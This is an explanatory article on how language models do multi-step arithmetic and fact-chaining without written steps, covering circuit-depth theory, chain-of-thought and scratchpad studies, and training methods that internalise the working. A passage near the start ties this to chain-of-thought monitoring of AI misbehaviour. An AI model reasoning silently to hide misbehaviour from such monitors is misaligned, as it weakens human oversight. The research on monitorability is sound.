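# Multi-step arithmetic and reasoning inside a language model, without written steps

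## What answering without written steps means

A large language model (LLM) does latent reasoning, also called implicit or no-CoT reasoning, when it solves a multi-step problem without writing down any of the steps. Written steps are called a chain of thought, or CoT. For example, to solve 3 + (2 − 1) × 5, a model can write "3 + 1 × 5", then "3 + 5", then "8". It can also write "8" immediately. In that case, it did the subtraction and multiplication inside the network, unless it had seen the sum in training or got the answer by luck.

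*Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025), the source of that example, defines the distinction precisely. It treats the model as a function that takes a text and returns one more symbol. Without CoT, the function runs once and its output is the answer. With CoT, each output is appended to the text and the function runs again, until it returns a stop symbol. The answer is the last symbol before the stop. The function is the same in both cases, but with CoT it can run many times, and later runs can use the results of earlier ones.

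How much a model can work out without written steps also matters to people who oversee AI systems, because they read its chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that the case for this kind of monitoring is strongest for tasks that a model cannot do without thinking in text. There are fewer of these tasks as models get better at reasoning without writing.

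### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or short groups of digits. It turns each token of the text into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, typically several dozen in a large model. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier positions in the text into each list, and a second calculation then changes each list separately. These calculations depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and stay the same from one question to the next. After the last layer, the model uses the list at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the program picks one. One run of the text through all the layers is called a forward pass. This design is called the transformer, and nearly all leading models use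 it.

Within a forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) treats the pass as a circuit whose depth is the number of layers. A longer prompt makes the circuit wider, because the network can work on more positions in parallel, but it adds no layers. Suppose a 60-layer model has computed 2 − 1 = 1 by layer 40. Only layers 41 to 60 can use that result, at this position or any later one. If the model writes down the 1, the token becomes part of the input, and all 60 layers can use it in the next forward pass.

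Korbak and colleagues describe the chain of thought as a working memory because, in an ordinary transformer, it is the only route by which information gets from later layers back to earlier ones. Models with looped layers, which apply the same block of layers several times to each token, have another route. A model that writes 200 tokens of reasoning runs 200 forward passes in a row on the problem before it starts on the answer.

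A single step of reasoning can take several layers, so sixty layers do not amount to sixty steps. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models reason, describes work that traced the recall of a single fact through four stages in different layers. Researchers therefore have to find out by experiment how many steps fit into one pass, because they can't work it out from the layer count.

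### Forward-chaining, with the facts in the weights

Forward chaining is a term from rule-based AI, the tradition behind the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s. These programs stored facts and if-then rules, and a separate part, the inference engine, applied the rules. The engine looked for a rule whose conditions matched the known facts, added the rule's conclusion to the facts, and repeated the process. Suppose a pump is running but no water is coming out. One rule is that if a pump is running and no water comes out, a pipe is blocked. Another is that if a pipe is blocked, the pump must stop. The engine reaches the decision to stop the pump in two rounds. (Backward chaining starts from a goal and works back to the facts it would need.) The engine kept each conclusion in a working memory, where later rules could use it and a programmer could inspect it.

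*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2026) includes the question of which element has the atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. The prompt contains neither fact, so both must come from the model's parametric knowledge, meaning the facts and procedures that training has stored in the weights. The ability to use one fact to find the other must come from there too. The model has no list of rules to search, and it doesn't write down 86. If it does derive 86, that result exists only as a pattern in the lists of numbers at some layer, and the layers above must use it to arrive at radon. Each recalled fact or operation whose result the next one uses is called a hop.

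Forward-chaining here describes the order of steps in the problem, which a network need not follow. One of the studies that Pan and colleagues review examined a small transformer that had learned to find paths through trees by working backwards from the goal, climbing one level per layer.

### What makes arithmetic large

"Large-scale arithmetic" can mean working with long numbers, such as multiplying two 20-digit numbers. It can also mean doing many operations, such as adding up 500 small numbers, or doing a long chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. A model might do well on one of these and badly on another, so a general claim that models can or cannot do large-scale arithmetic without written steps is not very useful.

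The quantity that separates a long column from a long chain is serial depth: the length of the longest run of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. The sum 3 + 8 + 5 + 9 + 2 + 7 + 4 + 6 = 44 takes seven additions. Someone who works from left to right does them in a row, but nothing in the problem requires that. Adding in pairs takes three rounds:

- 3 + 8 = 11, 5 + 9 = 14, 2 + 7 = 9, 4 + 6 = 10
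- 11 + 14 = 25, 9 + 10 = 19
- 25 + 19 = 44

Numbers can be added in rounds, with each round adding them in pairs and passing the sums to the next. Doubling how many numbers there are adds only one round, so a thousand numbers need ten. A network that handles many positions at once could in principle add this way, though a particular trained model may not.

A contrasting problem repeatedly applies a rule that halves a number if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds one. Starting from 7, eight rounds give 22, 11, 34, 17, 52, 26, 13, 40. This takes about as much work as the sum, but whether the fifth round halves or triples depends on the result of the fourth, and there is no evident way to do the rounds at once. Done one round at a time, the problem has a serial depth of eight, and a thousand rounds would have a depth of a thousand.

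Some problems fall in between. He and colleagues tested small transformers on long products in finite groups, the hardest of which can be pictured as a sequence of shuffles of five cards. Although each shuffle acts on the order left by the previous one, the work can be done in pairs, as with the sum, because two neighbouring shuffles combine into a single shuffle whatever order the cards are in. The number of rounds grows slowly with the length of the sequence, while the number of layers stays fixed. Without a CoT, the models were accurate only up to a certain length, which increased with the number of layers. Models that had learned to write out the running result solved every length tested, up to 128 shuffles. The theory behind this concerns inputs of ever greater length, so it does not predict the point at which a particular large model will fail.

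Adding 1 to 99,999 produces a carry that passes through every column, although chip designers have long had ways to compute all the carries in a few rounds. Long answers also make it harder to test whether a model can answer without written steps. A 20-digit answer usually takes several tokens, and the model produces each token after the first in a new forward pass that can use the digits already written.

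Real test problems tend to mix these demands. For *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Greenblatt generated 3,000 expressions with five to seven operations on whole numbers between −99 and 99. One of them is

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68))

where // means "divide and round down". The first bracket, 133, can wait or go first. The other five operations form a chain: −805, −27, 1836, −1901 and finally 2034. That makes six operations with a serial depth of five, which is a good deal closer to the halving-and-tripling rule than to the sum.

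Difficulty also depends on whether the numbers are in the prompt, as in all these sums, or the model must recall them, as in the Tesla question. To compare the two, Greenblatt gave Anthropic's Opus 4.5 a table for every hop, such as a list of Nobel laureates by year. With the question and tables repeated in the prompt, the model made two and three hops without error and four hops more than 75% of the time. Without tables, every model in the study scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. Recall does not explain the whole gap, because finding an entry in a table is an easy step that only requires matching strings.

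Recall can be parallel or serial. Adding Rosalind Franklin's age at death to the number of crusades to the Holy Land requires two independent facts. The models did better at adding up several such facts than at chains with the same number of hops, where each fact depends on the one before. The margin was smaller than Greenblatt had expected, plausibly because each extra fact, even an independent one, is another chance to make a mistake.

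### How a no-CoT test works

Greenblatt prompts the model to answer immediately in a fixed format: "No explanation, no words, no reasoning, just the number." Ten solved problems, each with only its answer, come before the real one to show the format. Where the provider allows it, the tester also starts the model's reply with "Answer:", so the next token has to be the answer or its beginning. Limiting the reply to a few tokens leaves no room for steps, even if the model doesn't follow the instruction.

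Many current models are reasoning models, which by default produce a chain of thought (CoT) before the visible reply. Users often can't read this CoT, but the provider reports how many reasoning tokens each reply used, and that count must be zero for a no-CoT answer. The visible reply must also contain no steps, because a model can still write them there when its reasoning mode is off. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), which tested an OpenAI model, combined the "low" setting for reasoning effort with a system prompt that demanded the final answer as the very first token, and found no reasoning tokens in the replies.

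Some tests put filler tokens with no relevant content, typically the numbers from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer. These are still no-CoT tests because the tester supplies the filler, so the model can't use it to carry an intermediate result back to the bottom layer. The filler lets the model do more computation in parallel, but it doesn't increase the number of steps the model can do in sequence.

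The most obvious way such a test can go wrong is that the model reasons without the tester noticing. Google's Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt used it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. He wrote the beginning of each reply for the model and marked a reply as wrong if it came back with reasoning attached. There is still a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned and OpenRouter did not pass the reasoning on, which would make the scores too high. The unusual set-up could also have made them too low, since the model had probably seen little like it in training.

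Longer outputs also let a model write out steps in the answer itself. Of the 37 test sets in the GPT-6 Astra study, 31 need only a one-token answer, but six require longer answers, in one case solutions to programming-contest problems. A model that writes a program can put a plan in the comments, which the computer ignores, and then follow it, and its count of reasoning tokens will still be zero. Even without comments, each line of code is text on which the next line can build. A good score on such a task is therefore weaker evidence of silent reasoning than a good score on a task with one-token answers.

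Memorised answers are harder to detect, because the reply shows no sign of them. When Greenblatt tested Opus 4.5 without CoT on well-known collections of competition mathematics, it got 80 to 90% right, and its success had no relation to how hard the problems were. That pattern suggests memorisation, since a model that works problems out should fail more often on the hard ones. Greenblatt also collected 907 problems from less exposed sources, including Hungarian school competitions. Opus 4.5 scored 45% on these, and its success rate fell as difficulty rose. The gap between the two scores does not measure memorisation, because the problems differ, but any tester can check whether success falls with difficulty. Random arithmetic problems avoid memorisation almost entirely. However, 7 would be a poor starting number for the halving-and-tripling test, because the rule comes from the Collatz conjecture,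 a famous unsolved problem, and introductions to it often print the full sequence from 7.

A model can also reach the right answer by a shortcut, which skips the intermediate steps even though the whole question never appeared in training. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may correctly answer "the United States" just because her name and that country often occur together, or because the United States is a common answer to questions about countries. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose opening name and answer might have appeared together in the training text. In one study that Pan and colleagues cite, performance dropped by a factor of nearly three once such shortcuts were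 removed. In another study, models doing arithmetic treated operations as if their order made no difference. This worked when the problems followed a fixed template but failed when the statements came in random order.

A model can also answer correctly by luck. On questions with four options, blind guessing scores 25%. The usual correction subtracts the chance rate and rescales what remains, so a raw 70% becomes (70 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 60%. Guessing can also work on open questions, because some answers are much more common than others. Greenblatt built the chains of recalled facts so that always giving the most likely answer would succeed less than 5% of the time. He applied the same limit to the intermediate values, because a model that guesses the middle of a chain and recalls only the end has made just one hop, even if the question contains several.

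## 2021 to 2023: why written steps seemed necessary

In 2021 the largest language models could write short Python programs but often could not predict what those programs would output. They also had trouble adding numbers of more than three digits. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, suggested that both failures came at least partly from asking for the answer in one forward pass. Because the number of layers is fixed, a model cannot use more computation on a harder problem before it starts to answer. To address this, they let the model write its intermediate results in a "scratchpad".

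### Scratchpads and chains of thought

For the addition test, Nye and colleagues took models with between 2 million and 1 billion weights and trained them on 100,000 sums of numbers with one to eight digits. They gave some models only the problems and answers, and gave others the working too, column by column from the right. For 29 + 57, for example, the working showed that 9 + 7 gives 6 and carries 1, and then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8. Models above a certain size learned to add when trained with the working, but even the largest failed without it. On numbers of nine and ten digits, longer than any in the training data, models trained without the working failed completely, while those trained with it did better the larger they were.

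Digit order is part of the difficulty. A model that writes a sum directly starts with the leftmost digit, which may depend on a carry from the far right, so it has to work out the carries before it writes anything. The scratchpad starts at the right, so each line only requires adding two digits and a carry.

Scratchpads also helped with evaluating polynomials, such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1, and with predicting the output of small computer-generated Python programs:

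| Task | Direct answer | With scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomials, four examples in the prompt | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Polynomials, after further training | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Python programs, three examples in the prompt | 11% | 26.5% |
| Python programs, after further training | 20% | 41.5% |

(The 26.5% comes from slightly more lenient marking.) On programs written by people, a model trained on only 374 tasks scored 5% with a scratchpad and 10% without one. With more training data, the model scored higher with the scratchpad.

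Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got a similar effect with no further training. They put a few solved problems, usually eight, in the prompt and wrote out the reasoning for each. One test question concerns a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the examples gave only answers, the model replied 27. When they included the reasoning, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9.

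The method worked only in models with around 100 billion weights or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and scored lower than when they answered directly. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step school word problems, the method more than doubled the scores of OpenAI's largest GPT-3 model and Google's largest PaLM model. Their scores on single-step problems rose very little or fell.

Wei and colleagues also tested two other explanations for the gain. Perhaps the model just needed more tokens, and so more computation, before answering. They had it write a row of dots as long as the equation it would have needed, and it scored about the same as with no dots. Or perhaps the worked examples just helped the model to recall relevant knowledge. They moved the reasoning to after the answer, and again the score hardly differed from that of a direct answer. So in these models the gain depended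 on writing the intermediate results before the answer. (Some later models do benefit from filler tokens.)

### The compositionality gap

In *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, Press and colleagues (2022) tested whether models could combine facts from their weights, rather than numbers supplied in the prompt as in word problems. A typical question was who won the Masters golf tournament in the year Justin Bieber was born. They also asked separately for his birth year and for that year's winner, which showed whether the model had both facts.

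The compositionality gap is how often a model gets a combined question wrong when it answers both parts correctly. It was around 40% for GPT-3 models and did not shrink as they got larger. Larger models recalled more single facts, but their ability to combine them grew more slowly. Press and colleagues narrowed the gap, again with written steps, by prompting the model to ask itself the follow-up questions and answer them one by one before giving its final answer.

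A gap of 40% also means that the models got about 60% of these questions right without writing anything down. Some of those answers may have come from the kind of shortcuts that Yang and colleagues later tried to exclude, so the figure doesn't show how often GPT-3 made two hops. But it's hard to read it as evidence that the models couldn't make two hops in a single pass. The gap looked discouraging in 2022 because scale didn't seem to help.

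### Long multiplication

By early 2023 the best models could add long numbers but not multiply them. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues introduced a test called MATH 401 in *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?* (2023). It has 16 groups of 25 problems, ranging from sums of one-digit numbers to logarithms, plus the identity e^(iπ) + 1 = 0. GPT-4 got 84% right and ChatGPT 74%. The next best model, InstructGPT, got 57%, and most of the others scored below 50%.

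ChatGPT made no mistakes on products of whole numbers up to 100. Both ChatGPT and GPT-4 failed all 25 products of whole numbers up to 100,000. Yuan and colleagues scored those products together with 25 sums and differences of numbers up to a trillion, and GPT-4 got 48% of the 50 problems right and ChatGPT 40%. Since neither model got any of the products right, GPT-4 must have solved 24 of the 25 sums and differences, and ChatGPT 20.

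MATH 401 let models write out steps, so it was not a strict no-CoT test. On long expressions with brackets, GPT-4 always wrote out steps and scored 96%. ChatGPT scored 68%. It sometimes wrote out steps and sometimes answered immediately, and its immediate answers were usually wrong. These scores are therefore poor evidence of what either model could do without written steps.

In one of its wrong answers, ChatGPT gave 71,786 × 21,638 as 1,551,402,068. The correct product is 1,553,305,468, so the first three digits and the last two were right. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in its own tests and explained it. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors. Here 6 × 8 = 48, so the product must end in 8. The first digit depends mostly on the first digits of the factors. A model can learn both regularities without learning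 to multiply. The middle digits depend on many smaller products and their carries, so a model can't get them from a similar shortcut.

Dziri and colleagues tested language models on multiplying numbers with up to five digits, solving logic puzzles, and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. When multiplying two three-digit numbers, ChatGPT got 55% right and GPT-4 got 59%. Accuracy fell to near zero as the numbers got longer.

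To test whether the models had just not seen enough multiplication, Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million products, with factors of up to three digits by three or four digits by two. It became nearly perfect on new products of the same sizes, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. Networks sometimes learn a general method long after they have fitted their training examples, so the team kept training for the equivalent of 60 passes through the data, at a cost of $50,000, but GPT-3 still did not learn one.

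Models trained on written steps also did nearly perfectly on problem sizes they had seen in training and failed on larger ones. This is evidence against the idea that the models lacked only written steps. Nye and colleagues had found that scratchpads helped with numbers somewhat longer than those in training, but written steps did not help with larger problems here.

Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were mostly matching pieces of calculation from their training data. The partial calculations needed for problems a model got right had appeared more often in that data than those needed for problems it got wrong.

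They also argued that these models would fail at long calculations in any case, because errors compound. If each of n steps goes wrong independently with probability ε, and a wrong step almost never leads to a right answer, the chance of a correct result is about (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1% per step, a 100-step calculation succeeds about 37% of the time.

The formula is right under those assumptions, but its result depends heavily on ε. At an error rate of 0.1%, the same calculation succeeds 90% of the time, and the argument doesn't rule out lowering the rate through better training. The formula also applies to written steps as much as to silent ones, unless the model checks its work and corrects mistakes. The argument therefore gives little reason to think that silent calculation in particular is severely limited.

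Later models have beaten all these scores. From 2023 on, researchers also found ways to train even small models to multiply long numbers without writing steps.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

In the same years, theorists were working out what a transformer can compute in one pass, whatever its training. They compared it with circuits made of simple gates. The important kind is the threshold gate, which takes any number of inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if at least k of them are 1, for some chosen k. (A gate that outputs 1 if at most k of them are 1 works the same way.)

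The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of such gates can solve if the number of layers stays the same for inputs of any length and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length, such as its square or cube.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that these circuits can reproduce anything a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision does in one forward pass. So if a problem lies outside TC0, no such transformer can solve it in one pass for inputs of every length. Limited precision here means that doubling the input length adds at most a fixed number of bits to each number inside the network. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) later extended the result to levels of precision far beyond anything practical.

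Merrill and Sabharwal suspected that the limit results from parallelism. Transformers handle all positions in a text at once, which makes training them on huge amounts of text affordable but leaves few steps that can happen one after another.

TC0 circuits can add long lists of numbers, even though they have a fixed number of layers. Adding in pairs would need too many layers, because a thousand numbers take ten rounds and more numbers take more. But threshold gates can count, which is much faster. If the thousand numbers are written in binary, one under another, each column contains at most a thousand 1s, and a number that size fits into ten binary digits. Counting all the columns at once therefore turns a thousand numbers into ten with the same total. A more elaborate version of this idea computes the total in a number of layers that doesn't depend on how many numbers there are. Long multiplication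 is in TC0 too, because it consists of adding shifted copies of one factor.

That shows only that the limit does not rule these problems out. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that transformers with a fixed number of layers can actually solve every problem in TC0 in one pass, if their precision grows as above and the list of numbers they keep for each token can get longer as the input does. In *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024) worked out the size needed for arithmetic when a model reads and writes numbers a few digits at a time, as real models do. The network doesn't have to grow at all to add many numbers. To multiply two numbers, the lists have to grow at most with the square of the number of digits.

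Li and colleagues proved that a transformer whose internal numbers each have a small, fixed number of bits, however long the input is, falls into a smaller class, AC0, which has no threshold gates. Such a transformer can't even determine whether a long enough string contains an odd number of 1s. Feng and colleagues showed that it can still add two long numbers, but that to add many numbers or multiply two, its size would have to grow faster than any fixed power of the input length.

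Every real model has fixed precision, but Feng and colleagues argue that 32 bits are enough to count as growing precision at the input lengths in use, and that 4 or 8 bits are not. In their experiments, lower precision had little effect on adding two numbers but clearly reduced accuracy at adding many numbers and at multiplying.

This theory did not rule out GPT-4 multiplying two five-digit numbers in one pass. Dziri and colleagues noted that transformers can in principle express all the tasks they tested. GPT-4 failed because, although suitable weights exist, training had not produced them. The same is true of the models that couldn't learn eight-digit addition in 2021, since adding two numbers is easier than multiplying them. Nye and colleagues were right that a single pass is limited, but that limit is not why their models failed to add.

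### Where written steps make a difference in principle

Finding the order of five cards after a long list of shuffles, a problem that He and colleagues gave their small transformers, is a better candidate for something a single pass can't do. Counting doesn't help because the order of the shuffles matters, and combining shuffles in pairs takes more rounds as the list grows. Complexity theorists believe, but haven't proved, that no circuit with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable number of threshold gates can handle lists of every length. The claim that transformers need written steps for this problem depends on that conjecture.

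Li and colleagues trained small transformers on this problem in three ways. Some learned from the final answer alone. Others learned to write out the order of the cards after every shuffle. A third group was trained to predict the order after each shuffle at the matching position in the input, but could not write it down and read it back. The researchers included this group to test whether written steps help only because they give the model more to learn from.

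Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5, even with the extra training targets. Models that wrote out each order solved the problem well. The contrast was similar when the task was to square a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by a prime. With written steps, a single-layer transformer was enough.

Written steps help because each token the model writes goes back into the first layer as input. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can imitate any circuit of T gates if it writes T tokens. At each step, attention retrieves the two inputs of the next gate, the rest of the layer computes the gate's output, and the model writes that output as a token that later steps can use.

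In a follow-up to their first paper, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal found that written steps help little if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input length, which would mean about ten steps for a thousand tokens. They help substantially when their number grows in proportion to the input length.

These theorems describe what some setting of the weights could do, but training may not find that setting. Written steps remove the theoretical obstacle, yet GPT-3 trained on multiplication with written steps still failed on longer numbers.

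The limits on a single pass may also not matter when the input is short, as Merrill and Sabharwal pointed out in 2022. Suppose a model has 60 layers and needs four of them to combine two shuffles, which is plausible because there are only 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs of five-card shuffles to learn. It can then do 15 rounds of combining in pairs, which is enough for a list of 2¹⁵ = 32,768 shuffles. The theorem still holds for this model, because it will fail on a long enough list, but testing it on a list of 20 would not reveal the limit.

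The theory also does not cover models that can run their layers more times on longer problems, as some looped designs can. A trained model can fail long before it runs out of layers, as Li and colleagues' transformers did because they never learned to combine shuffles in pairs.

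## 2023 to 2025: training models to absorb the written steps

Written steps show a model how to reach the answer during training, and they store its intermediate results when it works on a new question. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) tried to keep only the training benefit, with a model that learns from worked steps but answers without writing any.

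### Predicting a teacher's hidden states

The method starts with a teacher, a model that has learned to write out its steps. While it writes, every layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. With 12 layers and 47 tokens of working, that makes a grid of 12 × 47 hidden states, and the intermediate results are somewhere in it. The researchers picked one state per layer along a diagonal of this grid, starting with the lowest layer at the first token of working and ending with the top layer near the last. Training then has three stages:

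1. A second model, the student, learns to produce the answer from the question and the teacher's 12 selected states. It does not get the written steps.
2. A third model, the emulator, learns to predict those 12 states from the question alone. It predicts one state in each of its layers, so one pass takes the place of all the written working.
3. The student gets the emulator's predictions in place of the teacher's states, and the researchers train the two together on final answers only.

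Deng and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a family of small OpenAI models from 2019, with 808,000 products as training data. On products of two four-digit numbers, the 12-layer model got 29% right after training on answers alone and 97% with the new method. On five-digit numbers, the 12-layer model improved only from 1% to 10%, while a 24-layer model improved from 2% to 96%. They suggested that 12 layers might be too few for the calculation, but a later method got the same 12-layer model to 95%.

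Accuracy on four-digit validation problems depended on which of the teacher's states the emulator had to predict. It was 100% with the diagonal states, but 30% when all 12 states came from the first token of the written steps, before the teacher had worked anything out.

Word problems posed a different difficulty because their steps can often be written in more than one way. The total of 30 history books and 25 literature books can be written as 30 + 25 or 25 + 30, and the teacher's hidden states differ between the two. An emulator that minimises its average error will predict a point halfway between them, which matches neither. The researchers instead let the emulator choose between candidates, which raised the 12-layer model's score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 11% to 20%.

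Before the third stage, the researchers could translate the emulator's predictions back into words that resembled the teacher's steps. After it, the 24-layer model's accuracy had risen from 9% to 22%, but they could no longer do this.

### Deleting the steps a few tokens at a time

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, got better results with Stepwise Internalization, a simpler method that needs no teacher or emulator. The model first learns to write the full working. For 12 × 34, with all numbers written backwards so that the lowest digit comes first, the working is "8 4 + 0 6 3" (48 + 360) and the answer is "8 0 4". Training then continues on the same kind of problem with the first token of the working deleted, then the first two, and so on until the answer directly follows the question. At each stage the model has to compute a little more inside its layers,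 but it can still use the rest of the working.

Each deletion changes the task abruptly, and accuracy can collapse. To prevent this, the researchers reset the training algorithm's running statistics after each deletion and, in about 2% of cases, deleted extra tokens ahead of schedule. On seven-digit numbers, accuracy fell to zero and did not recover when they left out either precaution or deleted 16 tokens per pass through the data instead of eight. Deleting from the end of the working instead of the start was also much worse. The researchers suspect that the model can spread the early steps over all the positions of the question, whereas the last steps depend on earlier ones, so the model has only a few positions in which to compute them.

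The table gives the accuracy of the 12-layer GPT-2 on multiplication:

| Digits | Tokens of working | Trained on answers only | Predicted hidden states (2023) | Stepwise Internalization (2024) | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 46 | 29% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 × 5 | 74 | 1% | 10% | 95% | 100% |
| 7 × 7 | 148 | 0% | not tested | 95% | 100% |
| 9 × 9 | 246 | 0% | not tested | 99% | 100% |

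GPT-4 got 4% of the four-digit products right without written steps and none of the longer ones. With written steps it got 77% right at four digits, 44% at five and 3% at seven. The comparison with GPT-2 is uneven, since GPT-4 had five examples in its prompt and GPT-2 had trained on 808,000 products of the length being tested.

Twelve layers can replace 246 tokens of working, most of which is not serial. The digit products do not depend on each other, and long multiplication is in TC0, so a fixed number of layers can in principle be enough. The model also gets a new forward pass for each digit of the answer, although the digits already written do not include the carries. At 11 digits the model could no longer absorb all the steps, but by writing some of them out it could still get over 70% right at four times the speed of full written working.

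On word problems the method closed much less of the gap:

| Model | Trained on answers only | Stepwise Internalization | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 12 layers | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| GPT-2, 24 layers | 17% | 35% | 44% |
| Phi-3 (3.8 billion weights) | 28% | 31% | 74% |
| Mistral (7 billion weights) | 38% | 51% | 68% |

Without written steps, Mistral scored 51% and GPT-4 scored 44%, but GPT-4 scored 91% with them. The training barely improved Phi-3's score. A plausible reason for the contrast with multiplication is that long multiplication uses the same procedure every time, while in a word problem the model must first work out which operations to use.

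### Multiplication by columns

Long multiplication can be done one column at a time. For 37 × 46:

- Units: 7 × 6 = 42. Write 2, carry 4.
- Tens: 3 × 6 + 7 × 4 + 4 = 50. Write 0, carry 5.
- Hundreds: 3 × 4 + 5 = 17. Write 17.

The answer is 1702. The totals 42, 50 and 17 are the running sums. Each includes everything from earlier columns that affects later ones, but the answer shows only the last digits of 42 and 50. The 0 in 1702 could come from a total of 10, 40 or 50, so it isn't enough to work out the carry.

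The digits of the two factors, counted from the right, are a₀, a₁, a₂, … and b₀, b₁, b₂, …. The running sum of column k is the carry from column k − 1 plus every product aᵢbⱼ for which i + j = k. Dividing the running sum by 10 gives the next carry as the whole-number quotient and the answer digit as the remainder.

Multiplying two four-digit numbers involves 16 products of single digits. The last digit of the answer depends on one of them. The fourth digit from the right depends on ten (four in its own column and six through the carry), the fifth on 13, and the sixth on 15. Dziri and colleagues had pointed out that the leading digits are easier, even though they depend on the most products.

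### Inside a model that can multiply

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) analyzed a model that had learned multiplication through Stepwise Internalization. They used the smallest case they could find where the method works and ordinary training fails, which was multiplying four-digit numbers with a two-layer network that had four attention heads per layer. (A head is one of several attention operations that run in parallel in a layer.) After training on 80,800 products, the model got all 1,000 test problems right. When trained on answers alone, the same network got 81% of individual digits right but only about 1% of whole answers, and a twelve-layer network did no better.

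To see which input digits each model used, Bai and colleagues changed one digit at a time and measured the effect on every digit of the answer. The answer's middle digits depended on all the input digits they should in the successful model, but not in the failed one. They also fitted a linear formula to each model's hidden states to predict the running sum, and its predictions were far more accurate for the successful model.

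At each position in the text, a head in that model's first layer attends to just two digits, one from each factor, and stores the result there. Heads in the second layer then collect results from several positions. In one of the study's problems, 8331 × 5015, the third digit from the right comes from adding 3 × 5, 3 × 1, 1 × 0 and a carry of 1. The total is 19, so the digit is 9. Second-layer heads attend to the position of b₀ for the first product, the position of b₂ for the next two, and the position of the answer's first written digit for the pairs that determine the carry. The model computes every digit of the answer this way, using different positions.

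To combine two digits, an attention head adds a vector (a list of numbers) for one to a vector for the other, each with its own weight. The head can't multiply the digits, but this sum is enough to give each of the 100 possible pairs its own point, in ten clusters of ten, and later calculations can assign the right product to each point.

The final hidden state represents a digit n mainly through waves, such as the sine and cosine of 2πn/5, and a term that separates odd from even. Plotted in three dimensions, the ten digits form a pentagonal prism, with the even digits at the corners of one pentagon and the odd digits at the corners of the other. Each digit is opposite the one that differs from it by 5. This code suits column arithmetic, where each digit of the answer is the remainder after dividing a column's total by 10. Ordinary language models use similar waves for addition. The failed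 model's digits formed no visible pattern.

### Why ordinary training gets stuck

When trained on answers alone, the network quickly learned the first digit and the last two, then the third digit from the right. After that, only the four middle digits still had errors. All further training adjusted the weights to reduce those errors, but they did not shrink, even after 60 passes through the data. Bai and colleagues call this a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the weights can't improve the network, although a quite different setting would solve the problem.

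One likely reason is that training gives little reward for partial progress on a middle digit. A network that includes all but one of the products in a column will still get that digit wrong most of the time, so it does little better than a network that guesses.

The fix was to add a second training target. At each digit of the answer, two heads in the second layer were trained to produce an output from which a linear formula could calculate the running sum. For 37 × 46, the ordinary targets are the digits 2, 0, 7 and 1 (1,702 in reverse), and the added ones are 42, 50, 17 and 1. When the correct sum is 50, an estimate of 47 gives a smaller error than an estimate of 20, so training rewards partial progress. With this addition, the two-layer network got 99% right without training on written steps. It learned the outer digits first and then worked inwards. Its attention pattern resembled that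 of the first successful model, but one head also attended to all the necessary digits at once.

The experiment is good evidence that the two-layer network had the capacity to multiply and lacked only a suitable training signal. However, the running sums are worked steps in another form, and choosing them requires knowing the algorithm.

The University of Chicago's article about the study, *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?*, overstates the failure when it describes the model as trapped however long it trains or however large it gets. Deng and colleagues had already got 29% and 76% on four-digit products by starting from pretrained GPT-2 models and training them on answers alone, with ten times as many examples. Deng, Choi and Shieber cite MathGLM, a model with 2 billion weights that reached 95%, and another project that taught the 12-layer GPT-2 to multiply numbers of up to 14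 digits by mixing shorter and longer problems.

Zichao Wei (2026) argues in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that multiplying does not require information from distant positions. Wei arranged the binary digits of two numbers on a grid, filled in the product of each pair of digits, and trained a network of 321 weights to update each cell from its immediate neighbours. After training on numbers of up to 6 binary digits, the network multiplied numbers of 4,096 binary digits without error.

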